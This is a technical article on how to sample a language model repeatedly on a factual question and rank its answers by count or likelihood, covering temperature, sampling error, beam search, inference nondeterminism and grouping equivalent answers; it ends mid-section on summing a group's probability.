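# Ranking a language model's repeated answers to a factual question by likelihood and by count

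## What is counted and what is scored when a question is asked many times

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Given a question, it continues with an answer. Most systems pick each piece of the answer partly at random, so asking again may produce a different answer. Researchers make use of this by asking a model the same factual question dozens or hundreds of times and ranking the answers, either by how often each came up or by the probability the model assigns to it.

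The table shows such a list for a made-up example, with round numbers, in which a model is asked "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" 100 times. The canal opened in 1869, and digging began in 1859.

| Answer | Count | Share | Likelihood | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1869 | 33 | 33% | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 1859 | 21 | 21% | 0.24 | 1.43 |
| 1867 | 19 | 19% | 0.18 | 1.71 |
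| 1870 | 12 | 12% | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 1866 | 10 | 10% | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| 1854 | 5 | 5% | 0.06 | 2.81 |

Anyone who can ask the model the question can fill in the count and the share. The last two columns require the model's internal probabilities, which some companies hide.

### How a model produces an answer

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) explains that models write in tokens, which are pieces of text often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

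Suppose the model in the example writes a year as a three-digit token followed by a single digit. The first token is "186" with probability 0.6, "185" with 0.3 and "187" with 0.1. If the first token is "186", the second is "9" with probability 0.5, "7" with 0.3 or "6" with 0.2. If the first is "185", the second is "9" with probability 0.8 or "4" with 0.2. If the first is "187", the second is always "0". The whole likelihood column follows from these probabilities. Repeated runs can give different years because the model draws each token at random. About six runs in ten start with "186", and about half of those continue with "9".

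Temperature is a setting that changes the odds before each draw. The software divides every score by a number T before applying the softmax, which comes to the same thing as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the three first-token probabilities in the example go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 2 they flatten to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the top token, and as T grows without limit every token becomes equally likely. (The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the chance of finding a system in a state of a given energy.)

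Temperature never changes the order of the tokens at a single step, but it can change the order of whole answers. In the Suez example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the answer 1869 from 30% to 51%. It also puts 1867 just ahead of 1859, by 18.5% to 18.4%, although 1859 was well ahead at T = 1. This happens because the software rescales each step separately. Raising the probabilities of the six complete answers to the same power would have kept 1859 in second place, at about 28%. Zenn and Geiping (2026) point out in *When are likely answers right?* that no single token-level temperature reproduces that whole-answer rescaling in general. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which raising the temperature makes the outputs less varied over part of the range. They leave open how much this matters for real language models.

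Greedy decoding, the limiting case of temperature zero, takes the most probable token at every step. Here it takes "186", then "9", and gives 1869, which is also the most probable complete answer. But greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer. If the 0.1 on "187" moved to "185", 1859 would have probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, ahead of 1869 at 0.30, yet greedy decoding would still start with "186" and answer 1869. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found signs of this with real models on questions whose answers are just a name.

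In principle, greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but commercial services vary a little even at temperature zero, as the AI company Thinking Machines observed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The rounding of the arithmetic can depend on how many other users' requests the hardware is processing, and a tiny difference in a score sometimes changes which token is chosen. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the company sent one request 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, and got 80 different texts, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. An answer that is only a year or a name ends long before that, so for short answers this variation probably matters less than the variation from random draws.

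### Scoring an answer

The likelihood of an answer a to a question q, written P(a|q), is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the question and all the earlier tokens in view:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

The two-token answer 1869 has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Its negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.30 = 1.20. This equals the sum of the two tokens' NLLs, 0.51 and 0.69. People use the NLL partly because adding moderate numbers is safer on a computer than multiplying very small ones. A lower NLL means a more probable string. An extra token can never lower the total, so long answers tend to score worse than short ones regardless of quality.

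Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that the product for a complete string has to include the probability of stopping there. Without that last factor, the product is the probability that the output begins with "1869", which also includes outputs such as "1869, after ten years of digging". The Suez example assumes that the model always stops after the fourth digit. Real models often don't, and a script that doesn't account for this can compare the probability of a beginning with the probability of a finished answer.

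Tokenization causes another, smaller loss of probability. A model can spell the same characters with different tokens, such as "18" and "69" instead of "186" and "9". The exact probability of a string is the sum over all its spellings, and Vieira and colleagues count hundreds of them for "Hello, world". Researchers usually score only the standard spelling. The others typically have very little probability, so leaving them out seldom changes a ranking of short answers.

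### Why count and likelihood estimate the same quantity

Sampling an answer uses the same token probabilities that go into P(a|q). So at temperature 1, if the software leaves every token available, one run produces exactly the string a with probability P(a|q), and over many runs the share of samples equal to a approaches P(a|q). Counting answers therefore estimates their likelihood, just as tossing a coin many times estimates its bias.

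The share of samples that give an answer is a noisy estimate of that answer's probability. It is right on average, with variance p(1−p)/n for an answer of probability p and n samples. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for mathematical reasoning, but it holds for any kind of answer. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, the typical error is about 4.6 percentage points, so a count of 33 instead of the expected 30 is unremarkable. Noise also explains the one disagreement in the table, where 1870 ranks above 1866 by count but below it by likelihood. The likelihood has no such error, and one can compute it even for a string that never appeared in a sample.

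Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question at temperature 1 from three open models. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a likelihood of 0.761 (NLL 0.27), "Volvo" 0.012 (NLL 4.42) and "BMW Group" 0.001 (NLL 6.91). The expected counts in 1,000 samples are therefore about 761, 12 and 1. The dataset's answer, "Volvo Buses", had a likelihood close to zero and never appeared in the samples.

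Counts estimate P(a|q) only when answers are sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Many systems discard improbable tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together pass a threshold. With k = 2, the Suez model can no longer produce 1870 or 1866, and the share of 1869 rises from 30% to about 42%. Counts then estimate the trimmed distribution. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but with both kinds of cut-off, so their shares approach a distribution slightly different from P(a|q).

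Count and likelihood also differ when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Many different passages of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them, which nobody can compute directly. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026), a study of reasoning tasks, instead samples many continuations and tallies the answers. For such models, counting is the only practical way to estimate an answer's probability. The same is true when a model's makers hide its token probabilities, as was the case for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues used shares of the sampled answers in place of likelihoods.

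A likelihood belongs to one exact string, while a count usually covers every string that gives the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". When a model can word an answer in several ways, the likelihoods of all the wordings have to be added together before they are comparable with the count.

### Three uses of the list

People want a ranked list for different reasons, and a list that serves one purpose can fail at another.

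The most direct use is choosing an answer, either the most frequent one, a method called self-consistency in *Which Answers Agree?* (2026), or the one with the lowest NLL. Both methods correctly pick 1869 in the Suez example and wrongly pick BMW in the Volvo example.

Another use is measuring uncertainty, which depends more on how the samples are spread across answers than on which answer comes first. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. A user who sees only one of those answers can't tell that the next run might contradict it. By this measure, the top answer on the Suez list should be checked against a second source because only a third of the samples gave it, even though it is right. The Volvo list misleadingly looks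 much safer.

The list can also help to find out what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct answer on the list with every incorrect one and take the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. On the Suez list, the correct answer ranks higher in all five pairs. The Volvo list has two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which make eight pairs, and ranking by likelihood puts the correct answer higher in three of them. That is a poor result, but it gives the model partial credit, while simply marking "BMW" wrong would give it none.

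Zenn and Geiping compared likelihood with correctness for Qwen and Olmo models, on benchmarks mostly of mathematics, science, medicine and code. Across questions, likelier answers were more often correct, but among repeated answers to a single question, likelihood was not a good guide to correctness. So, at least on this kind of material, a score that helps decide which questions a model can handle may be of little help in picking the best of its answers to one question.

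### Where the practice came from, and what the probability means

Using an answer's probability to measure confidence goes back at least to *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), which tried to correct those probabilities for question answering. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) tested whether these probabilities match how often the answers are right, a property called calibration. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented 4,326 short factual questions and measured confidence by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often each answer came up.

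P(a|q) is the probability that the model will produce a certain string, which is not by definition the probability that the string is true. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives two reasons why these probabilities should differ. First, a model trained only to predict text learns from what people write, which is a skewed record of the world. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Second, a model trained further to answer correctly as often as possible should put all its probability on its best guess, just as someone predicting tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time does best by always saying "heads". Such a model could give the same answer 100 times even if that answer had a 40% chance of being wrong.

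The argument means that an answer's share isn't guaranteed to match its accuracy, but the two can still be usefully related. OpenAI found that in every model it tested, more frequent answers were more often correct. For o1-preview, a reasoning model of that time, an answer's share roughly equalled its chance of being right.

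## Drawing the samples: how many, at what temperature and by what method

Studies differ widely in how many answers they draw per question. OpenAI drew 100 and Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000, while studies that measure uncertainty often use 10 to 20. Ten draws can be enough to find the leading answer to one question but far too few for another, so it helps to estimate the number needed before sampling.

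### Rare answers and the error of a share

If an answer has probability p, N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. When p = 0.001, 1,000 draws miss the answer 37% of the time, even though its expected count is one. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3/p draws, or 3,000 in this case.

By the same rule, an answer that never appears in N draws probably has a probability below 3/N. "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples, which shows only that its probability was probably under 0.3%. Establishing that it was close to zero required the likelihood.

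For an answer that does appear, its share of the draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). A share of 0.6 from 100 draws has a standard error of about 0.05, so the model's actual probability could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

| Draws | Standard error of a share of 0.6 | Chance of missing a 1% answer | Chance of missing a 0.1% answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
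| 10 | 0.155 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.049 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | practically zero | under 0.01% |

The standard error is misleading when an answer's share of the draws is near 0 or 1. If all 100 draws agree, the formula gives an error of zero, but an answer with probability 0.97 would still appear in all 100 draws about 5% of the time.

### Naming the most frequent answer

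Identifying the most probable answer takes enough draws to separate it from the runner-up. Let g be the gap between their probabilities, p₁ and p₂. Both answers' shares come from the same N draws, so the standard error of the difference between them is the square root of (p₁ + p₂ − g²)/N. In the Suez example, 1869 has probability 0.30 and 1859 has 0.24, so g is 0.06. With 100 draws, the standard error is 0.073, larger than the gap, and roughly one list in five would put 1859 ahead. About 400 draws would reduce that to one in twenty.

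Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, prove a guarantee that requires knowing only the gap and the number of possible answers. Their experiments on language models are mostly about reasoning tasks, but the proof applies to independent draws of any kind. With K draws and A possible answers, the most probable answer gets the most votes with probability at least

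1 − (A − 1) exp(−K g²/2)

The proof compares the top answer with one rival at a time. Each draw scores +1 if it gives the top answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is at least g. The chance that the K scores add up to zero or less is then at most exp(−K g²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. Adding up this chance over all A − 1 rivals gives the bound.

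With ten answers and a gap of 0.1, the bound guarantees 94% at K = 1,000. At K = 100 it is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Yet if the top answer has probability 0.19 and the other nine have 0.09 each, 100 draws give the top answer at least about a 70% chance of winning outright, by a normal approximation. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every set of probabilities with that gap. For the Suez question, it requires about 2,600 draws to guarantee 95%, though 400 would be enough.

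The number of draws needed does depend on the square of the gap, though. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) constructs a case with two answers of probability (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2, where the gap g is tiny, and shows that a vote over 1/g² draws or fewer still has a fixed chance of going wrong. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly four times as many draws.

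The number of draws needed also depends on the size of the two shares. According to *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025), if two answers have probabilities p₁ > p₂, the chance that the less probable one ties or beats the other in N draws is below exp(−N(√p₁ − √p₂)²). Shares of 0.15 and 0.05 need less than a fifth as many draws to reach the same bound as shares of 0.55 and 0.45, although the gap is ten points in both cases. When the shares are smaller, fewer draws land on either answer, so the difference between their counts is less noisy.

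### One question and a whole dataset

Ten draws per question can be enough to estimate a dataset average. With ten draws, the share of correct answers to any one question can have a standard error as large as 0.16. Across 1,000 questions, these errors are independent and mostly cancel, so the average accuracy of a single draw has a standard error of at most 0.005. If the questions are a sample from a larger population, the choice of questions adds an error of up to about 0.016, which extra draws per question do not reduce.

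Voting complicates this because the accuracy of the most frequent answer changes with the number of votes. A model that answered every question the way it answers the Suez one would score 30% with a single draw, a little over 75% with a vote among 100 draws, and close to 100% with several thousand. So average accuracy over a dataset, even if measured precisely with ten votes per question, is not a precise estimate of accuracy with a hundred.

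People often use a stored pool of answers to estimate how a smaller vote would have done, usually by picking random subsets from the pool, which adds noise. *Which Answers Agree?* introduces Plurality-U, which uses the count of each answer to calculate the exact average over every subset of a given size. The paper's tests use 1.4 million stored outputs from models that reason before answering. The method removes the noise from picking subsets, but the pool is still a finite sample of what the model could have produced.

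The paper also shows why it's a mistake to store only whether each answer was right. If 40% of the draws are correct, the vote succeeds when the other 60% are scattered over many wrong answers but fails when they all give the same wrong answer. The right and wrong marks would be identical in both cases.

### What temperature does to the shares

When each answer is a single token, the effect of temperature is easy to calculate. If three answers have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the software squares these shares to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. It then divides each by their total, 0.38, which gives new shares of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

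At the lower temperature, the gap between the top two answers grows from 0.20 to 0.42, so identifying the most common answer with the same confidence takes only about a fifth as many draws. But rare answers become even rarer. If the shares at temperature 1 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.19 and 0.01, the last answer falls from 1 in 100 draws to about 1 in 3,800, and 1,000 draws at the lower temperature would probably miss it.

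This rule doesn't carry over to longer answers. *Power-SMC* (2026) and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) both attribute the discrepancy to dividing by a new total at every token. In the Suez example at temperature 0.5, the total at the first token is 0.46. The total at the second token is 0.38 after "186" and 0.68 after "185". The share of 1867 is therefore 0.18² / (0.46 × 0.38), and the share of 1859 is 0.24² / (0.46 × 0.68), so the two are almost equal. 1859 loses ground because its second token was already nearly certain, so lowering the temperature can raise that token's probability only slightly.

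Lowering the temperature can change which answer ranks first. In the variant where "185" has probability 0.4 and "187" has none, 1859 leads 1869 by 0.32 to 0.30 at temperature 1, but 1869 leads by 0.46 to 0.29 at temperature 0.5. Drawing more samples at the lower temperature would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes how lowering the temperature for each token favours openings that lead to many unlikely endings, while sharpening the distribution over whole answers favours openings that lead to a few likely ones. A later paper with the same short title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), proves that the two procedures can produce almost entirely different outputs even with two tokens. For example, one opening token might have probability 0.4 and always lead to the same answer, while another has probability 0.6 and leads to 100 equally likely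 answers. At temperature 1, the first answer has a 40% share and each of the others has 0.6%. At a per-token temperature of 0.1, the first answer's share falls below 2%.

Apart from their purely mathematical parts, these papers are all about reasoning, where outputs are far longer than a name or a year. The distortion is probably smaller for such short answers, but the Suez variant needs only two tokens.

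Cut-offs cause a different problem because they can make an answer impossible to draw, however many samples are taken. Suppose we apply top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.85 to the original Suez model. The tokens "186" and "185" have a combined probability of 0.9, so the software drops "187", and with it the answer 1870, which had a 10% share. It keeps 1854, which had only 6%, because it trims one token at a time, regardless of the probability of the complete answer. The remaining shares all grow by a ninth. If the likelihoods are available, the fault is easy to spot, because an answer with a likelihood of 0.10 would be missing from 100 draws by chance only about three times in 100,000.

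### Listing the likely answers with beam search

Random draws often return the same answer more than once. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew 10 answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Google's Gemma 3 4B. For answers of two to four tokens, about 30–50% of the draws repeated an earlier one. These repeats are needed to rank answers by count, but they add nothing to a ranking by likelihood, because anyone who can see the token probabilities has an answer's likelihood the first time it appears.

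Beam search avoids repeats, so it produces likelihoods but no counts. At each step it extends every partial answer by every possible next token and keeps the M most probable results. With M = 2, it starts the Suez question by keeping "186" and "185", then compares all their continuations and ends with 1869 and 1859. It would also find 1859 in the variant where greedy decoding misses it. It can still miss a probable answer by dropping its opening too early, and it needs access to token probabilities.

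Fadeeva and colleagues used the list to measure uncertainty. They had a second model compare the meaning of the greedy answer with that of each of 10 alternatives, then averaged the dissimilarities to get an uncertainty score. They weighted random draws equally and beam search answers in proportion to their likelihoods. They then used the prediction–rejection ratio to measure how much a system would gain by declining the questions with the highest scores. The ratio is 0 for declining questions at random and 1 for declining those with the worst answers first.

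Averaged over six datasets, beam search raised the ratio for all six models tested. But four of those datasets supply a passage to read or a set of options. The results on the two that test memory alone, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, are more mixed. For five of the models they were:

| Model | TriviaQA, random draws | TriviaQA, beam search | WebQuestions, random draws | WebQuestions, beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
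| Gemma 3 4B base | 0.755 | 0.766 | 0.715 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 4B instruct | 0.549 | 0.413 | 0.415 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 0.576 | 0.654 | 0.445 | 0.504 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.616 | 0.662 | 0.382 | 0.411 |
| Qwen 3 8B base | 0.668 | 0.680 | 0.462 | 0.484 |

The margins of error are mostly 0.02 to 0.03, so the gains for the Gemma and Qwen base models are hard to distinguish from noise. The Llama gains on TriviaQA and the loss for the instruction-tuned Gemma are more convincing.

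The paper also compares the errors of beam search and random sampling. The beam search estimate has no random error, but it ignores answers outside the beams. If the beams hold total probability m, its error is (1 − m) times the difference in average dissimilarity between answers inside and outside them. Random sampling with M draws has a typical error of σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity from draw to draw. By the paper's rule, beam search should be more accurate when its error is smaller than σ/√M.

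Fadeeva and colleagues derive a simpler threshold from this, m > 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for M = 10. On TriviaQA, 22.7% of questions met it. The threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't sufficient for every distribution. They present it as if it were, but the derivation sets σ to its largest possible value. Suppose the beams hold 85% of the probability and all agree with the greedy answer, while the other 15% contradicts it completely. The beam estimate is then off by 0.15, while an estimate from ten random draws is typically off by only 0.11.

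On smaller subsets of 500 questions, the researchers also tried random draws at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.7. On TriviaQA, the best temperature was 1.0 for Gemma and 1.2 for Llama, but beam search scored higher than both, with 0.771 against 0.742 for Gemma and 0.623 against 0.610 for Llama. The researchers used weights to correct for temperatures other than 1.0, but these weights ignore the separate normalization of probabilities at each token, so the comparison may be a little unfair to those temperatures.

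Beam search always returns different strings, but some of them may give the same answer. When Gemma was asked which Beethoven symphony is the "Pastoral", its ten beams included "sixth" (0.314), "6" (0.169), "6th" (0.104) and "six" (0.023). These took up four of the ten places but all give the same correct answer, with a combined probability of 0.61.

### Steering draws away from earlier ones

In *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, Park and Cho (2025) sample answers at random but steer each new one away from those already drawn. Before choosing each token, their software lowers the score of any candidate that would make the answer resemble an earlier one. A small language model estimates the resemblance from the unfinished text. They then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability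 under the steered one, which corrects the bias from steering on average.

With 16 answers per question, Park and Cho measured how well the resulting uncertainty scores separate right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TriviaQA, steering raised the result from 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and from 0.72 to 0.85 for OPT-13B, an older model. Park and Cho describe the advantage as clearer on ambiguous or free-form questions than on TriviaQA, but in their results the average gain over ordinary sampling was at least as large on TriviaQA.

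The method has to draw its answers one after another, so the waiting time grows with the number of answers. The raw counts are meaningless without the weights because the method is designed to suppress repeats. Weighting reduces precision somewhat. By the usual measure, 16 steered answers gave at least as much precision as six or seven independent ones. That measure accounts for the noise in the weighted shares but not for the benefit of seeing more distinct answers.

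### When the draws are not independent

All the sample-size formulas assume that one draw has no influence on the next. Ordinary software can break this assumption without any error message.

A cache is one common cause. To save money, some software stores the reply to a request and returns the stored text when the same request comes again. A hundred requests then yield one real draw and 99 copies, and the perfect agreement looks the same as that of a very confident model. A sharp drop in response time after the first request is a clue. A better check is to request a long paragraph twice with the same settings, because two independent draws at temperature 1 will almost never match word for word. Partial caching is harder to notice. If 100 replies consist of ten real draws that each appear ten times, a share of 0.6 has a standard error of 0.15, about three times what the formula gives for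 100 independent draws.

Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random number generator, also produces the same answer every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server setting that makes output repeatable even above temperature zero when the user supplies a seed. This is useful for reproducing an experiment, provided each draw has its own seed.

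Asking again within one conversation makes the draws depend on each other, because the earlier answers become part of the text the model continues. The second draw then comes from P(a | q, first answer) instead of P(a | q). The model may repeat its first answer for consistency, or switch because a repeated question suggests that the answer was wrong. If the draws are independent, the chance that two consecutive answers match is the sum of the squared shares of each answer, which is 21% for the Suez model. If 60% of consecutive answers match, or almost none do, the draws are influencing each other. Comparing the first half of the list with the second can also reveal drift. Starting a new conversation for each draw prevents earlier answers from affecting later ones.

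### Why temperature zero can still give several answers

Greedy output can vary with a server's load because the server splits up long sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the order of additions, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The company found that the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result every time, so the changing order isn't mainly caused by processor cores finishing at unpredictable times, as is often claimed.

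The prompt in the company's 1,000-request test was "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and the outputs first differed on his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26. LMSYS later reduced the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, its serving software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also alter greedy output, especially in models that reason at length.

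In a list of short answers, this fault typically appears as two answers at temperature zero where there should be one, often with one far more frequent than the other. Those frequencies do not estimate the model's probabilities. "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of outputs because rounding occasionally changed which of two close tokens ranked first, and its probability at that point was presumably near that of "Queens". If the token probabilities show that the top two tokens are almost tied where the answers diverge, rounding is the likely cause. If they are far apart, the server may be ignoring the temperature setting, or the provider may have changed the model partway through the run.

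## Deciding which answers count as the same

Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1900 Olympic Games, which were held in Paris. Using invented probabilities, say its most probable replies are "Lyon" with 0.24, "Paris" with 0.22, "Paris, France" with 0.10 and "In Paris" with 0.04, and many rarer strings share the remaining 0.40. "Lyon" is the most probable string, but Paris is the most probable answer because its three wordings add up to 0.36. Counting exact strings has the same problem. Over 100 samples, "Lyon" will come first more often than not, even though about 36 of the samples will be wordings of Paris.

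### How much wording matters

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, named this effect after the strings, or surface forms, that compete for a fixed total of probability. In their example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, is asked for the most populous nation in North America. It ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A.". To correct for this, they divided an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". This raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on one of easy school science. The division compensates for rare wordings but doesn't find an answer's other wordings or add up their probabilities, so sampled answers still need to be grouped.

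Later work suggests that the competition matters less when the prompt lists the options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that competition can't change the choice if the strings outside the options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, "whirlpool bath" would still win even if the other 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle". On three multiple-choice tests, competition could have affected at most 5% of the choices of instruction-tuned models given the options and two worked examples. For the strongest models, Holtzman's division generally reduced accuracy.

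When a model answers from memory, the prompt lists no options, so the wording of its answers can vary, but the same check still works on a list of samples. In the Olympic example, Paris leads Lyon by 0.12 after grouping, and strings outside both groups hold 0.40 of the probability. Other wordings of Lyon among those strings could reverse the result, so someone should check them before choosing an answer.

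Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found that wording still affects multiple-choice scores in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. In a small model they trained, replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on easy science questions by about 8 points. That comparison favors the correct option, since the other options were not paraphrased. When every option had paraphrases, the accuracy of the English version of the model fell from 72.3% to 70.5%. Janeiro and colleagues score each option by its single most probable wording because they want to test whether the model has learned the fact in any form. Ranking sampled answers requires adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings, because by the most probable wording alone, Lyon would still beat Paris, 0.24 to 0.22.

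### Matching strings

Exact matching takes little computation, but it treats "Paris" and "paris" as different answers. Because it never merges different strings, its only errors are splitting equivalent answers into separate groups, which makes the model look less sure than it is. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used string matching to group the 100 answers to each question in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper behind OpenAI's SimpleQA, so some of the shares they measured may be too low.

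Normalised matching converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and articles before comparing answers. This groups "paris" and "Paris." with "Paris", but not "Paris, France" or "In Paris", so Lyon would still win. Extra rules can drop a leading "in" or a country after a comma, and a list of aliases can handle cases like "NYC". Rules can also introduce errors, as when a script that deletes all punctuation turns 1.5 into 15.

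Asking for the answer in a fixed form, such as the name alone, often helps more. A one-word limit is too strict, because it can change which answer is most common. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put questions such as "Name a tree" to 105 models. Most of the leading answers were the same with and without the limit. Oak, for example, made up 94% of answers with it and 95% without it. But when asked to name a painter, the models most often chose Picasso (59%) with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

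String matching is hard to beat for short trivia answers. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, drew ten answers per question on TriviaQA and compared an exact-match vote with a method that picks the answer closest in meaning to the others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote got 72.7% right and the better of the method's two versions got 75.7%. The scores were 56.1% and 55.5% with Qwen3 8B, and 86.3% and 86.4% with Llama 3.3 70B. Oh and Lee had used TriviaQA questions to train their method, which may have given it an advantage.

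### Judging meaning

A language-inference model is a small model trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The software takes the answers in turn and adds each to the first group it matches, or starts a new group if it matches none. One hundred samples form 4,950 pairs, each of which would need checking in both directions, but identical strings need no comparison. If normalised matching has already reduced the samples to eight distinct strings, only 28 pairs remain.

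These models were trained on complete sentences that people wrote, and they can misjudge short replies. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The inference model gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same. Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists, made the opposite error, giving an average of 0.91 to contradictory pairs that differed only in the key fact.

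Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that reads the question along with each answer. A judge model marked sampled replies as right or wrong, and the encoder learned to place correct replies to the same question close together and wrong ones farther from them. Uncertainty scores based on this encoder averaged 0.76 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.68 for the best existing method. The encoder also needs less computation because it processes each answer once instead of each pair.

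How often does an inference model group short answers wrongly? The audits differ:

- *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked the groups for 100 questions with ten replies each and found 94% accuracy. Most of the errors were refusals in different words that the model had put in separate groups.
- *Anchor and Check* (2026) found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong. On TriviaQA and another set of factual questions, switching from normalised matching to a small inference model made every agreement-based uncertainty score worse, by 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100.
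- McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, used questions with several right answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. Where a person had found more than one meaning among the replies, the inference model agreed with that person on 85% of pairs.

Comparing answers with a full language model takes the most compute. Farquhar and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and asked whether the first implied the second. When McCabe and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, it agreed with the person on 84% of the same pairs, so the extra compute brought no improvement there. A language model can also extract the short answer from each reply, so that string matching can compare them. This takes one call per reply instead of one per pair.

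Asking a model to read all the replies and pick the consensus works less well. Oh and Lee found that Llama 3.1 8B picked a member of the largest group for 76.8% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 74.9% for picking a reply at random. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 93.0% and 91.7%. They grouped replies by exact match, so in some of the misses the model may have sensibly counted different wordings as the same answer.

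A reasonable compromise is to match normalised strings first and use a model only for answers that don't match. *C³PO* (2026), a benchmark with images and sound, does this when it compares replies with reference answers. For bare names and years, I expect string matching to settle most comparisons, and a person can check the few remaining strings.

### Adding up a group's probability

The probability of an answer group G is the sum of the likelihoods of its distinct strings:

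P(G|q) = Σ P(a|q), taking each string a in G once

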